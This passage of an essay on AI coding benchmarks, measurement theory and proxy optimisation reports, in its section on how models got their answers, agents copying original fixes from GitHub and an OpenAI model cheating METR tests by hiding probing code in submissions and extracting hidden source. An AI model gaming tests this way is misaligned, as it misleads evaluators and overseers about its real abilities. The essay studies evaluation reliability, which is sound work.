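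Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. About half the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

Dividing by the human acceptance rate adds uncertainty that METR's error bars don't include. The 68% human rate is based on only 47 patches, so it has a margin of about 13 points either way. The model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 62% if the true human rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. The adjustment also treats every rejection of a previously merged human patch as noise, and assumes that the same noise lowers the AI acceptance rates in proportion.

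The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches show differences between models that don't appear in the test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but acceptance by maintainers hardly improved, because many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 raised the number of passing patches only to 63, and most of its improvement over Opus 4 was in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

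METR also found that acceptance by maintainers improved more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This result is weak. Its standard error is 5.5, so it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among only the models that led the benchmark at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance improved faster than test scores.

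The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study's figures may not apply to later models.

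### What is known about 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated this maintainer review with 2026 models, but several later studies examine the same gap in other ways.

He et al. collected requirements from real review comments, such as the one on Pydantic, and built 303 repair tasks around similar requirements in other projects. Each task has one test for the bug and another for the requirement. Across four language models, 644 repairs fixed the bug, but 221 of them (34%) broke the requirement. The agents received the requirement in writing, so unfamiliarity with the project's customs can't fully explain these failures. The 34% figure isn't an estimate for everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks where a plausible fix could break the requirement.

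FrontierCode, the source of the warning-message example, comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution, and a patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Lu and colleagues report that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Some criteria turn human judgements into automatic checks. For instance, the scorer tests whether an agent's own tests are useful by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. A language model reads the patch to assess code quality. The low scores partly reflect the choice of difficult tasks, so they don't show how often maintainers would reject ordinary AI patches.

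*SWE-Gate* and FrontierCode both use constructed tasks, while *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares real pull requests before and after upgrades to newer models. For the move from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in July 2026, the estimated change in how pull requests fared was −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.3 to +0.7), based on almost 14,000 pull requests. For the move to Opus 5.5 in September, it was −1.7 points (interval −5.9 to +2.6). Neither result is distinguishable from no change, but developers may give harder jobs to a better model, which would hide an improvement.

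A merge is also only a proxy for good code, because reviewers miss things. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and compares them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. Little that was visible at merge time predicted which changes would need fixing.

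### Working code that is insecure

People who ask an agent to write a document importer rarely specify that it should withstand attacks. The importer may then handle every ordinary archive correctly but still let a malicious one write files outside the intended folder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents write code with such vulnerabilities.

The benchmark starts with 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts adapted from their companies' Java code. Each vulnerability is used for three tasks, with the affected function removed in the first, the whole file in the second, and a larger part of the project in the third, which makes 450 tasks in total. The agent has to write the missing code from a description of what the code should do, which never mentions security. Hidden functional tests check that the code works,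 and hidden security tests carry out a known attack on the running program.

Six agents using 2026 models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed both the functional and security tests most often, but on only 25.1% of tasks. The other five passed both on 16.4% to 24.7%. So for every agent, at least 65% of the working solutions failed the security tests. Agents that took more steps didn't write more secure code.

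A security score alone would also be misleading, since an agent that writes nothing passes every security test. Wu and colleagues therefore use the share of tasks that pass both sets of tests as their main result.

Each task comes from a place where software had a known vulnerability, and the researchers favoured large projects and complicated repairs, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. But code that withstands the known attack may have other vulnerabilities, and users may not notice them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites research in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in its security.

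### Tests that reject correct work

A scoring rule can also be too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one issue in pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that fixes the issue but gives the function a different name crashes the tests and scores 0. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the issue didn't mention. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that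 fixed three.

OpenAI chose these problems for its audit because models often failed them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the unaudited problems may include more.

METR's gap of 24.2 points depends on the assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR had checked a small group of failed patches and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues, but the group wasn't a random sample. If the tests wrongly rejected patches more often than this check suggests, maintainers would have accepted more of the models' work than METR estimated, and the true gap is smaller.

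Unfair tests also increase the advantage of a model that has been exposed to the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests depend on a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning identified the parameter using information about a later Django release. An equally capable model without that information would probably have scored 0.

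OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the audit's results for the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Many had overly strict tests or left out requirements, and a few had misleading instructions. Others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The engineers chose incomplete tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%.

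Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on these 731 tasks was 80.3%, but only 65.9% to 72.6% of them were sound, depending on the review. So even if the best model solved every sound task, it must have passed some broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete fixes that the tests accepted, guessed a hidden requirement or known the original solution.

### How the model got its answer

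Scoring only the final submission also leaves out how the model produced it. In METR's August 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original programmer's solution on GitHub, which hosts the projects. A copy of that solution would have passed the tests, so the researchers had to look for these attempts and remove them.

Such decisions can largely determine the result when METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In its simplest form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is σ(*a* − *b* log *t*), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, and *a* and *b* are estimated from the results. The probability is one half when log *t* = *a*/*b*. Because this gives the logarithm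 of the horizon, a modest shift in the curve can multiply the horizon several times over. In the March 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

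| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks, so the upper limit rises to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The first two treatments also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

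METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged the model's abilities from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

### Cheap proxies for compressed models

Engineers compress language models to make them cheaper to run. They may store each of a model's numerical weights in 3 or 4 bits instead of 16, or skip some of its layers of calculation, a method called early exit. They want to know whether the answers get worse, but they usually measure something easier, such as how often the compressed model picks the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original.

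*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compared such proxies with ratings of whole answers. Kaplan gave 220 prompts to compressed and original versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The prompts covered English prose, Chinese prose, short programs, simple arithmetic, and harder math and programming problems. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every answer from 1 to 7 without being told which version had produced it.

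The 4-bit version differed from the original by no more than 0.3 points, the smallest difference Kaplan considered important. The 3-bit version lost 0.7 points on average, but losses ranged from 0.09 on arithmetic to 1.11 on the harder problems. One early-exit version answered 6 of 27 math problems correctly, down from 19.

Agreement between models was a poor guide to these losses. Kaplan measured agreement as 1 − ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|, where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to each possible next token *x*. A value of 1 means the probabilities are identical. The 3-bit model agreed with the original less on English prose than on the harder problems, but lost only 0.46 points there. A different word in an explanation is often just as good, whereas a different number in a calculation is usually wrong. Across individual answers, the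 correlation between agreement and loss of quality was only 0.19.

A model's confidence in its next token also doesn't measure how much that token affects the outcome. In an earlier experiment, Kaplan found that Qwen was almost equally confident about digits (average probability 0.999) and punctuation marks (0.989). Replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for punctuation marks.

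Another common proxy, *perplexity*, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is supposed to be better. It is the inverse of the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to each token. One early-exit answer got stuck repeating a phrase and had a perplexity of 1.151, or an average probability of 0.87. The original model's sensible answer had a perplexity of 1.239, or an average probability of about 0.81. The useless answer scored better because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

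The judge is also a proxy, so Kaplan tested it. Its ratings of two sets of answers from the same unmodified model differed by only 0.05 points on average, and it never gave 6 or more to an answer that a program had found wrong. English and Chinese prose have no such check, so the case for the judge there depends on its consistency, on two other language models that ranked the versions in the same order, and on Kaplan's own reading of 32 judged answers, in which he found no rating to dispute. The losses may be smaller in larger models, which usually tolerate compression better.

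## Whether measuring itself abstracts from concrete behaviour

Unit tests can give the same mark to a patch that a maintainer would merge and one that a maintainer would send back. A defender of the tests can say that they only check whether the code runs correctly, and that the mistake is reading "passed" as "finished". A critic can answer that the procedure itself leaves out the difference between the patches, however people interpret the result. The dispute matters in practice because a careful label would fix a problem of interpretation, but if the procedure is at fault, a label can only warn people that the difference is missing.

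Philosophers of measurement have worked out the defender's view in detail. A Marxist tradition originally concerned with prices has developed the critic's view most fully.

### Numbers that mirror chosen relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the *representational theory of measurement* as the most influential mathematical theory of measurement. On this theory, people measure things by assigning numbers to them so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things. For example, when someone puts two objects, *a* and *b*, on opposite pans of a balance, *a* is heavier if its pan sinks. Putting both on one pan makes a combined object, *a* ∘ *b*. A scale of weight is then a function *f* such that *f*(*a*) > *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* is heavier than *b*, and *f*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

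Neither condition mentions colour or shape, so a gold ring and a lead pellet that balance each other get the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explain that the theory uses many-to-one mappings because one number may stand for several objects, such as different rods of the same length. It is no fault in a balance that it doesn't measure the ring's colour. On this view, answers A and B to the woman with ketoacidosis are, like the ring and the pellet, equal in the one respect being measured, here the one that the diagnosis rule tracks. Anyone who concludes that they are equally good advice is going beyond the measurement.

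The theory also gives an exact sense to "reading too much into a number". An object at 60 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. On an *ordinal* scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any other labels in the same order would do as well. Many grades in AI evaluation may be ordinal. *IatroBench*, for instance, grades the harm done by omissions from 0 to 4. If one model gets 2 and 2 on two questions and another gets 0 and 3, their averages are 2 and 1.5, so the second model looks less harmful. If the top two grades were labelled 5 and 10 instead of 3 and 4, the order of the grades would be the same, but the averages would be 2 and 2.5, and the second model would look more harmful. Unless the designers have reason to think that the steps between grades are equal, the comparison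 of averages depends on how they chose to label the grades.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that the limits of benchmarks depend on how well people justify the inferences they draw from scores, not on the benchmarks themselves. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the builders. It argues that benchmarks are "made, not found" and inherit the omissions and priorities of the communities that make them. It also cites researcher David Schlangen's distinction between what a benchmark claims to measure and what its dataset tests.

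The representational theory justifies a score only if the things being scored already stand in the relation that the numbers are supposed to mirror. For weight, we can check this with a balance. A pass rate mirrors the relation "passes more of these tests", but we can't tell from the arithmetic whether it also mirrors "is better at programming". The psychologist S. S. Stevens was more permissive and counted any consistent, non-random assignment of numbers as measurement in a broad sense. Every benchmark score is a measurement by his definition, so calling it one is much less reassuring. Philosophers haven't settled what the representational theory amounts to, and Rizza (2025) argues that recent discussions have cut it off from the scientific work that motivated it.

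A more radical way to defend a score is to deny that it leaves anything out. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, a view called *operationalism*. On this view, length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly two concepts. "Coding ability" would then mean passing the tests, and the maintainers in METR's study would have measured something else. But then no one could say that the test score overstates coding ability. Realists about measurement object that scientists couldn't make sense of "accuracy" and "error" if no quantity existed apart from the procedure. Even Bridgman allowed two procedures to share a name only while their results agreed within experimental error, and the tests and the maintainers disagreed on about half the passing patches.

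### Abstraction in the marketplace

The German economist and critical theorist Alfred Sohn-Rethel (1899–1990) thought that people can abstract from the differences between things in their actions without doing so in their thoughts. His *Intellectual and Manual Labour*, first published in German in 1970, starts from the observation that a thing cannot be used and sold at the same time. While goods stand in a shop window at a fixed price, nobody may use them, and everyone assumes that they do not change physically. The sale changes only who owns them. In the sale, the goods differ only in price, which is a quantity.

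The traders don't think this way. A customer may try on a coat, ask for a demonstration or imagine wearing it. Sohn-Rethel's example is sodium chlorate, which one buyer might want for the garden and another for a bomb. Their purposes are entirely different, but the act of exchange has the same form. He concludes that the abstraction is "not in mind, but in fact". It belongs only to the act of exchange, and the people involved don't notice it because they are thinking about how they will use the goods.

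Sohn-Rethel called this *real abstraction*. According to O'Kane's *The Critique of Real Abstraction*, the sociologist Georg Simmel had already used the term in 1900, attributing the abstraction to the minds of individuals trading in a market. Marx was concerned with several kinds of abstraction but never used the term. Sohn-Rethel drew on Marx's remark that people equate their products in exchange without being aware of it, and located the abstraction in the act of exchange rather than in the mind.

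Sohn-Rethel also made the much larger claim that exchange, which produced the first coins in Ionia around 680 BC, was the origin of the abstract concepts of Greek philosophy and, later, of modern science. That claim would need historical evidence. An argument about AI scores needs only the smaller claim that a practice can go ahead in the same way regardless of how the things it deals with differ and what the people involved think about the differences.

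### Berry's argument about language models

David Berry's March 2026 blog essay *Real Abstraction Without Exchange* argues that language models carry out an operation of the same form. Before a language model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. These numbers work like coordinates, giving every token a position in one shared space with many dimensions. The difference between a word about carpentry and a word about philosophy becomes a distance between two positions in that space.

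Berry finds three elements of Sohn-Rethel's account in language models: things that differ in kind, an operation that sets the differences aside, and a common measure that makes the things comparable. In a market, the things are goods, the operation is exchange and the measure is price. In a language model, the things are pieces of text, the operation is encoding and the measure is geometric position. He insists that the two have the same logical form and don't merely resemble each other. Unlike a market, the model has no buyers or sellers, since a program does the encoding. Berry also makes the political point that whoever controls training shapes the geometric space, whereas someone who types a prompt can only use it as it stands.

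Berry's most striking evidence is a passage from the 1977 doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the founders of modern deep learning. Berry credits Leonardo Impett and Fabian Offert with finding it. Hinton was working on computer vision, where a program must choose between rival hypotheses about a scene, such as whether a dark patch is a shadow or a hole. To choose, the program must score the hypotheses on one scale. Hinton recalled Marx's argument that goods must have something in common, since otherwise nobody could explain how they come to have prices. He thought that hypotheses with scores must also have something in common, and wrote that "the obvious candidate is probability".

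Berry infers that the logic of exchange was already part of the design of these systems. The passage shows only that Hinton used Marx's argument to explain how one could score hypotheses. Linking that to the embeddings in today's language models would need further evidence. Berry's notes also mention that Frank Rosenblatt, whose perceptron was an early neural network, named the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek as one of his main influences, which complicates the link to Marx.

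Hinton's comparison is about scoring, so it is more relevant to benchmarks than the rest of Berry's essay is. Two hypotheses that each have a probability of 0.3 may describe completely different scenes, just as a coat and a length of linen may have the same price.

### From prices to benchmark scores

Berry writes about tokenisation and embedding, and doesn't discuss how evaluators grade a model's answers. In *Vector Media*, a conference talk on image models, Impett and Offert (2025) also place the problem in how models represent their material. Nobody appears to have applied Sohn-Rethel's idea to benchmark scoring, so what follows extends it.

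A closer precedent comes from sociology. In 1998 Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens wrote about *commensuration*, which makes different qualities comparable by turning them into amounts of one common quantity. Their idea doesn't depend on Marx or on any claim about what traders fail to notice.

Commensuration is easiest to see when a rubric combines two qualities. Suppose a rule gives a share *w* of the mark for the right diagnosis and 1 − *w* for telling the patient to go to hospital. Answer B, which has the diagnosis but no urgent advice, scores *w*. Another answer names the wrong disease but sends the patient to hospital at once, and scores 1 − *w*. The two answers tie at *w* = 0.5, while answer B scores higher at 0.7 and lower at 0.3. The weight sets how much a correct diagnosis makes up for a lack of urgent advice. Somebody has to choose that weight, and a reader who sees only the total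 can't tell which quality earned the points.

Whole fields can do this too. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, based on interviews and on archives covering AI research from 1956 to 2021, contrasts benchmarking in AI with the way most sciences judge work. In most sciences, researchers weigh several values and slowly reach agreement through peer review and citation. AI research moved to benchmarking, in which progress means higher accuracy on set tasks. The study argues that deep learning and benchmarking strengthened each other, because deep learning was unusually good at raising accuracy and its opacity made it harder to judge in the older way. Campolo's *State-of-the-Art* (2025) notes that organisers have also used benchmarks to run competitions that periodically rank models.

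Benchmark scoring has the three elements that Berry lists, since answers differ in kind, a program discards most of the differences, and a number makes the answers comparable. A balance has the same elements. Its beam tilts according to weight, not colour, whether or not anyone is watching. If real abstraction means only that a physical procedure responds to some properties and not to others, then every measuring instrument performs it, and this is compatible with the representational theory. Real abstraction adds something only if it explains a case in which correcting the reader's beliefs would not be enough.

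### Grading stored answers again

An evaluator who has kept the answers can grade them again by a different rule. If the diagnosis benchmark kept the full text of answers A and B, someone could later grade each on whether it tells the woman to go to hospital, and A would get 1 and B would get 0. METR did something like this when it asked maintainers to judge patches that had already passed the tests.

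Whether this works depends on what the evaluator kept. Let *r*(*y*) be the record of answer *y*. A new rule *t* can grade the records only if the new mark depends on nothing outside them, so that *t*(*y*) = *g*(*r*(*y*)) for some function *g*. If the record is the full text, every rule that judges only the text meets this condition. If the record is only the old mark *s*(*y*), the new rule cannot grade A and B, because they have the same old mark and no function *g* can map it to both 1 and 0.

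Between these extremes, an evaluator can answer some new questions from the record but not others. An evaluator who kept a finished patch can have its design reviewed, but can't find out from the patch alone whether the agent copied it from GitHub. Some behaviour never took place, such as the questions a model might have asked if the test had allowed more than one reply, and finding out about it would take a new experiment.

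Outsiders usually have less data to work with. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) proposes a way to decide whether a published ranking of two agents is sound. It separates stable comparisons from those in which, for example, two verifiers (programs or people that check the result) disagree, the data are too imprecise, or the order depends on what the score is meant to estimate. The method covers only questions that released logs can answer, because most public agent leaderboards don't release the data for a fuller analysis. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) report in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that companies now announce results mainly in press releases and blog posts. When a post gives only scores, readers can't regrade the outputs behind them.

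The answers survive grading and can be re-graded, which is compatible with both views. A defender of scores can point out that the difference between A and B was in the files all along, and that the first rule left it out of the scores. This doesn't contradict Sohn-Rethel, who never claimed that exchange destroys the differences between goods. In his account, goods have to stay physically unchanged for the sale to take place, and sodium chlorate can still kill weeds or explode afterwards.

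How people used the score in the meantime is more revealing. Suppose the hospital that buys the top scorer ends up with a model that answers like B. The staff who bought it may have been thinking about patients' safety the whole time, like Sohn-Rethel's customer who imagines using the goods, but their decision didn't depend on whether the model gives urgent advice. Grading the answers again a year later corrects what the hospital knows, but it doesn't change which model advised patients during that year.

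The parallel is incomplete, because the hospital could have read some answers before it bought. Awareness also affects exchange and evaluation differently. Sohn-Rethel held that if traders were thinking about the abstractness of what they were doing, they would no longer be exchanging. An evaluator can know that a rule doesn't cover urgency, run the benchmark anyway and get the same result. A hospital that knows about the gap can run a second test. For evaluation, then, the defender is mostly right. The scoring program drops the difference, but people can recover it from the stored answers, and the harm comes from decisions they could have made on better information.

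### When the score trains the model

Training is a harder case for the defender, because the score changes the model before anyone interprets it. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), a history of the idea of error, shows how this differs from older kinds of measurement. Around 1800, astronomers and mathematicians treated error as the distance between an observation and an unknown true value. They combined many observations to get the best estimate, and their calculations had no effect on the star they were observing. In machine learning, a *loss function* measures the difference between the output a model gives and the output its developers want. The training program then uses that measurement to change the weights of the model being measured.

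A reward has the same double role. When the diagnosis rule is a medical model's only reward, the difference between A and B doesn't affect the reward. The same training run produces the same model whether the developer believes the reward covers safe advice or knows it doesn't.

A careful label therefore can't solve the problem here. Writing "does not measure urgency" beside every reward in the log would leave the updates unchanged. This is the case that Sohn-Rethel's idea fits best, because the process runs the same way whatever the people in charge think. A defender of measurement can still reasonably blame whoever chose the reward, but that concerns a decision about what to build, and the warning in representational theory against reading too much into numbers no longer applies.

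Stored answers also help less in training than in evaluation. If a trained model's answers have lost the urgent sentence, regrading them by a new rule will show that the sentence is missing, but it won't restore the sentence or change the model. The developer can instead go back to a saved earlier version of the model, grade its answers by a better rule and train again.

Training does not always remove what the reward leaves out. Raising the probability of answer A also raises the probability of the urgent sentence in it, so a model that usually gives the advice may keep giving it. Developers also often combine several rewards, and another one may cover urgency.

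### Objections to "real abstraction"

Every description leaves things out. The word "tree" applies to oaks and palms alike, and a doctor's note that a patient "has fruity-smelling breath" omits almost everything about her. If this were a fault, nobody could say anything, so a score isn't suspect merely because it is abstract. A particular score may still leave out the wrong things. The comparison with description also applies less well to training, because rewarding a model changes it.

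Another objection to Berry's example is that embeddings keep a great deal of qualitative difference. If a coat costs the same as twenty yards of linen, their price tags are identical, but the tokens "coat" and "linen" have different coordinates, and a program can normally look up which token a starting position belongs to. Later layers of the model also adjust each position to fit the surrounding words, so "bank" next to "river" ends up in a different place from "bank" next to "loan". Berry makes part of this point in another post, *What is Vector Space?* (2026), where he explains that larger spaces make it possible to keep individual things distinct, and that current systems use far more dimensions than the data strictly need.

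This considerably weakens the comparison between embeddings and prices. Berry's observation that the model places all text in one common space still holds, and so does his point about who controls that space. The objection weakens the extension to benchmarks much less, because a right-or-wrong mark discards far more than an embedding does and so is more like a price.

The most thorough criticism, Manning's *On the bourgeois concept of real abstraction* (2025), targets the term itself. Manning shares the Marxist aim of explaining capitalism but thinks "real abstraction" hinders it. Supporters of the term say that "value" differs from "tree" because people produce value by their actions, whether or not they have the concept. Manning replies that the same is true of sadism or friendship, since someone can be sadistic without knowing the word. Manning holds that "value" and "tree" both name patterns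 in the world, and that treating value as abstract in some further way requires supposing a separate immaterial realm from which it acts on ours. Manning also argues that Sohn-Rethel, who criticised Kant for dividing thought from matter, kept the division and only gave it a historical origin.

Manning's practical worry is that calling something a real abstraction ends inquiry too early, because people can then use the label to explain its power without finding out how it works. Campolo describes a similar change in statistics, quoting the philosopher Ian Hacking on the astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, who applied the mathematics of measurement errors to whole populations in the nineteenth century, after which abstract properties of a population came to count as real qualities. People who talk about "the model's reasoning score" can easily do the same by treating an average over some questions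 as a measurement of a thing inside the model.

Other critics accept the term but disagree about where the abstraction comes from. Manning reports that Moishe Postone, Roberto Finelli and John Milios trace it to capitalist production or to the abstraction of labour, while Peter McLaughlin and Oliver Schlaudt suggest it could come from technology. A technological origin would fit Berry's account, in which abstraction takes place without any exchange, but it would also take the idea far from the marketplace that Sohn-Rethel was trying to explain.

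Manning accepts that a thing's particular features play no role in some processes. In the essay's example, a wooden chair is a commodity because of how people produce, move and sell chairs, not because of its wood or nails. Those processes largely determine which chairs get made, and they all happen in the ordinary material world. AI scores can be described in the same way, without a special term. A program compared each answer with the name of a disease, a developer trained the model on the result, and neither step depended on whether the answer told the woman to go to hospital.

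## Why optimising a partial score can damage what it leaves out

Optimising a reward is likely to damage a property it ignores when that property competes with the rewarded one for something limited. If the length of an answer is limited, for example, more space for diagnosis leaves less for urgent advice, which the diagnosis reward ignores. Without such competition, the ignored property doesn't have to get worse. Economists identified this problem in rewards for employees long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

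### Paying for one task out of several

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents thought they would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills.

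In their model, a worker finds effort tiring and divides it among several tasks. The employer sees noisy measures of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on those measures. Much of the analysis assumes that an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of any other. Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. Once there is a bonus for test scores, an hour of test preparation earns her more than an hour of class discussion and is no more tiring, so even a small bonus is a reason to switch every hour she can. If she values discussion for its own sake, she will switch fewer hours.

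So the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that it is usually best to avoid strong financial incentives inside firms. He gave the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

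The harm a bonus does also depends on what people would have done without it. Education Next's discussion of Holmström's work gives the example of a school that spends three weeks on test preparation. The school loses a lot if those weeks would otherwise have gone to excellent teaching, and much less if not. Likewise, a diagnosis-only reward can do more damage to a medical model whose answers usually include when to seek care than to one whose answers rarely do.

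Holmström and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs, so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest. Splitting them is harder when both kinds of task are parts of one answer, as diagnosis and urgent advice are.

### An optimiser with an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the worker with a program that optimises whatever proxy it is given. They describe the state of the world, *s*, by *L* attributes, and people's utility, *U*, increases with every attribute. A resource limit, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, rules out some states. *C* also increases with every attribute, so each one uses up some of the shared resource. Each attribute *k* has a lowest possible value, *bₖ*. The proxy depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, with *J* < *L*, and the program eventually raises the proxy as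 high as the resource limit allows.

According to their Theorem 1, if the program settles in a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy. The program could then use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, which would increase the proxy. The original state would then not be the highest-scoring one, as a final state must be.

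Theorem 1 doesn't settle whether people end up worse off, because the gains in the measured attributes may be worth more than the losses in the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system to show how this balance can change. The system has four attributes: ad revenue (*A*), quality of engagement (*B*), diversity of content (*C*) and community well-being (*D*). Utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. The designers choose *A* + *B* as the proxy, leaving out *C* and *D*. Well-being, in particular, is extremely hard to measure.

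Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the system starts at the illustrative values (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. If *A* and *B* rise together while *C* and *D* fall together, the results are as follows.

| *A* and *B* (each) | *C* and *D* (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
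| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, improving the proxy benefits users overall, because raising *A* from 1 to 1.1 lowers *C* by only about 0.015. Once *A* is 7 and *C* is 1, raising *A* by another 0.05 lowers *C* by about 0.45. The last 1% of improvement in the proxy lowers utility by almost two points, but someone watching only the proxy would see only improvement.

Whether optimising the proxy lowers utility also depends on where the system starts. A system that starts at (3, 3, 3, 3) has a utility of 12 and uses only 36 of the 100 units of resource. Optimising the proxy still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but utility ends higher, at 14.1.

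### When the loss has no limit

Utility in this example can't end below 14.1, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimisation can make things worse without limit. It requires that for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is *compact*. Here, that means roughly that if you move far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or has utility below *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any level, however bad, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

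A case with two attributes shows why the condition matters. Suppose the proxy is *x* and leaves out *y*, both start at zero, and the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 0. If utility is *x* + *y*, losing a unit of *y* allows a gain of one unit of *x*, which people value just as much. Utility therefore stays at 0 however far *y* falls. The condition fails because a state with *x* at a million and *y* at minus a million is possible and no worse than the start.

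Now let utility be −(2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ), so that each further unit of *y* lost lowers utility twice as much as the one before, and each further unit of *x* gained raises it half as much as the one before. Utility starts at −2. Only the minimum value of *y* limits the damage, so utility ends at about −8 if that minimum is −3 and at about −1,024 if it is −10.

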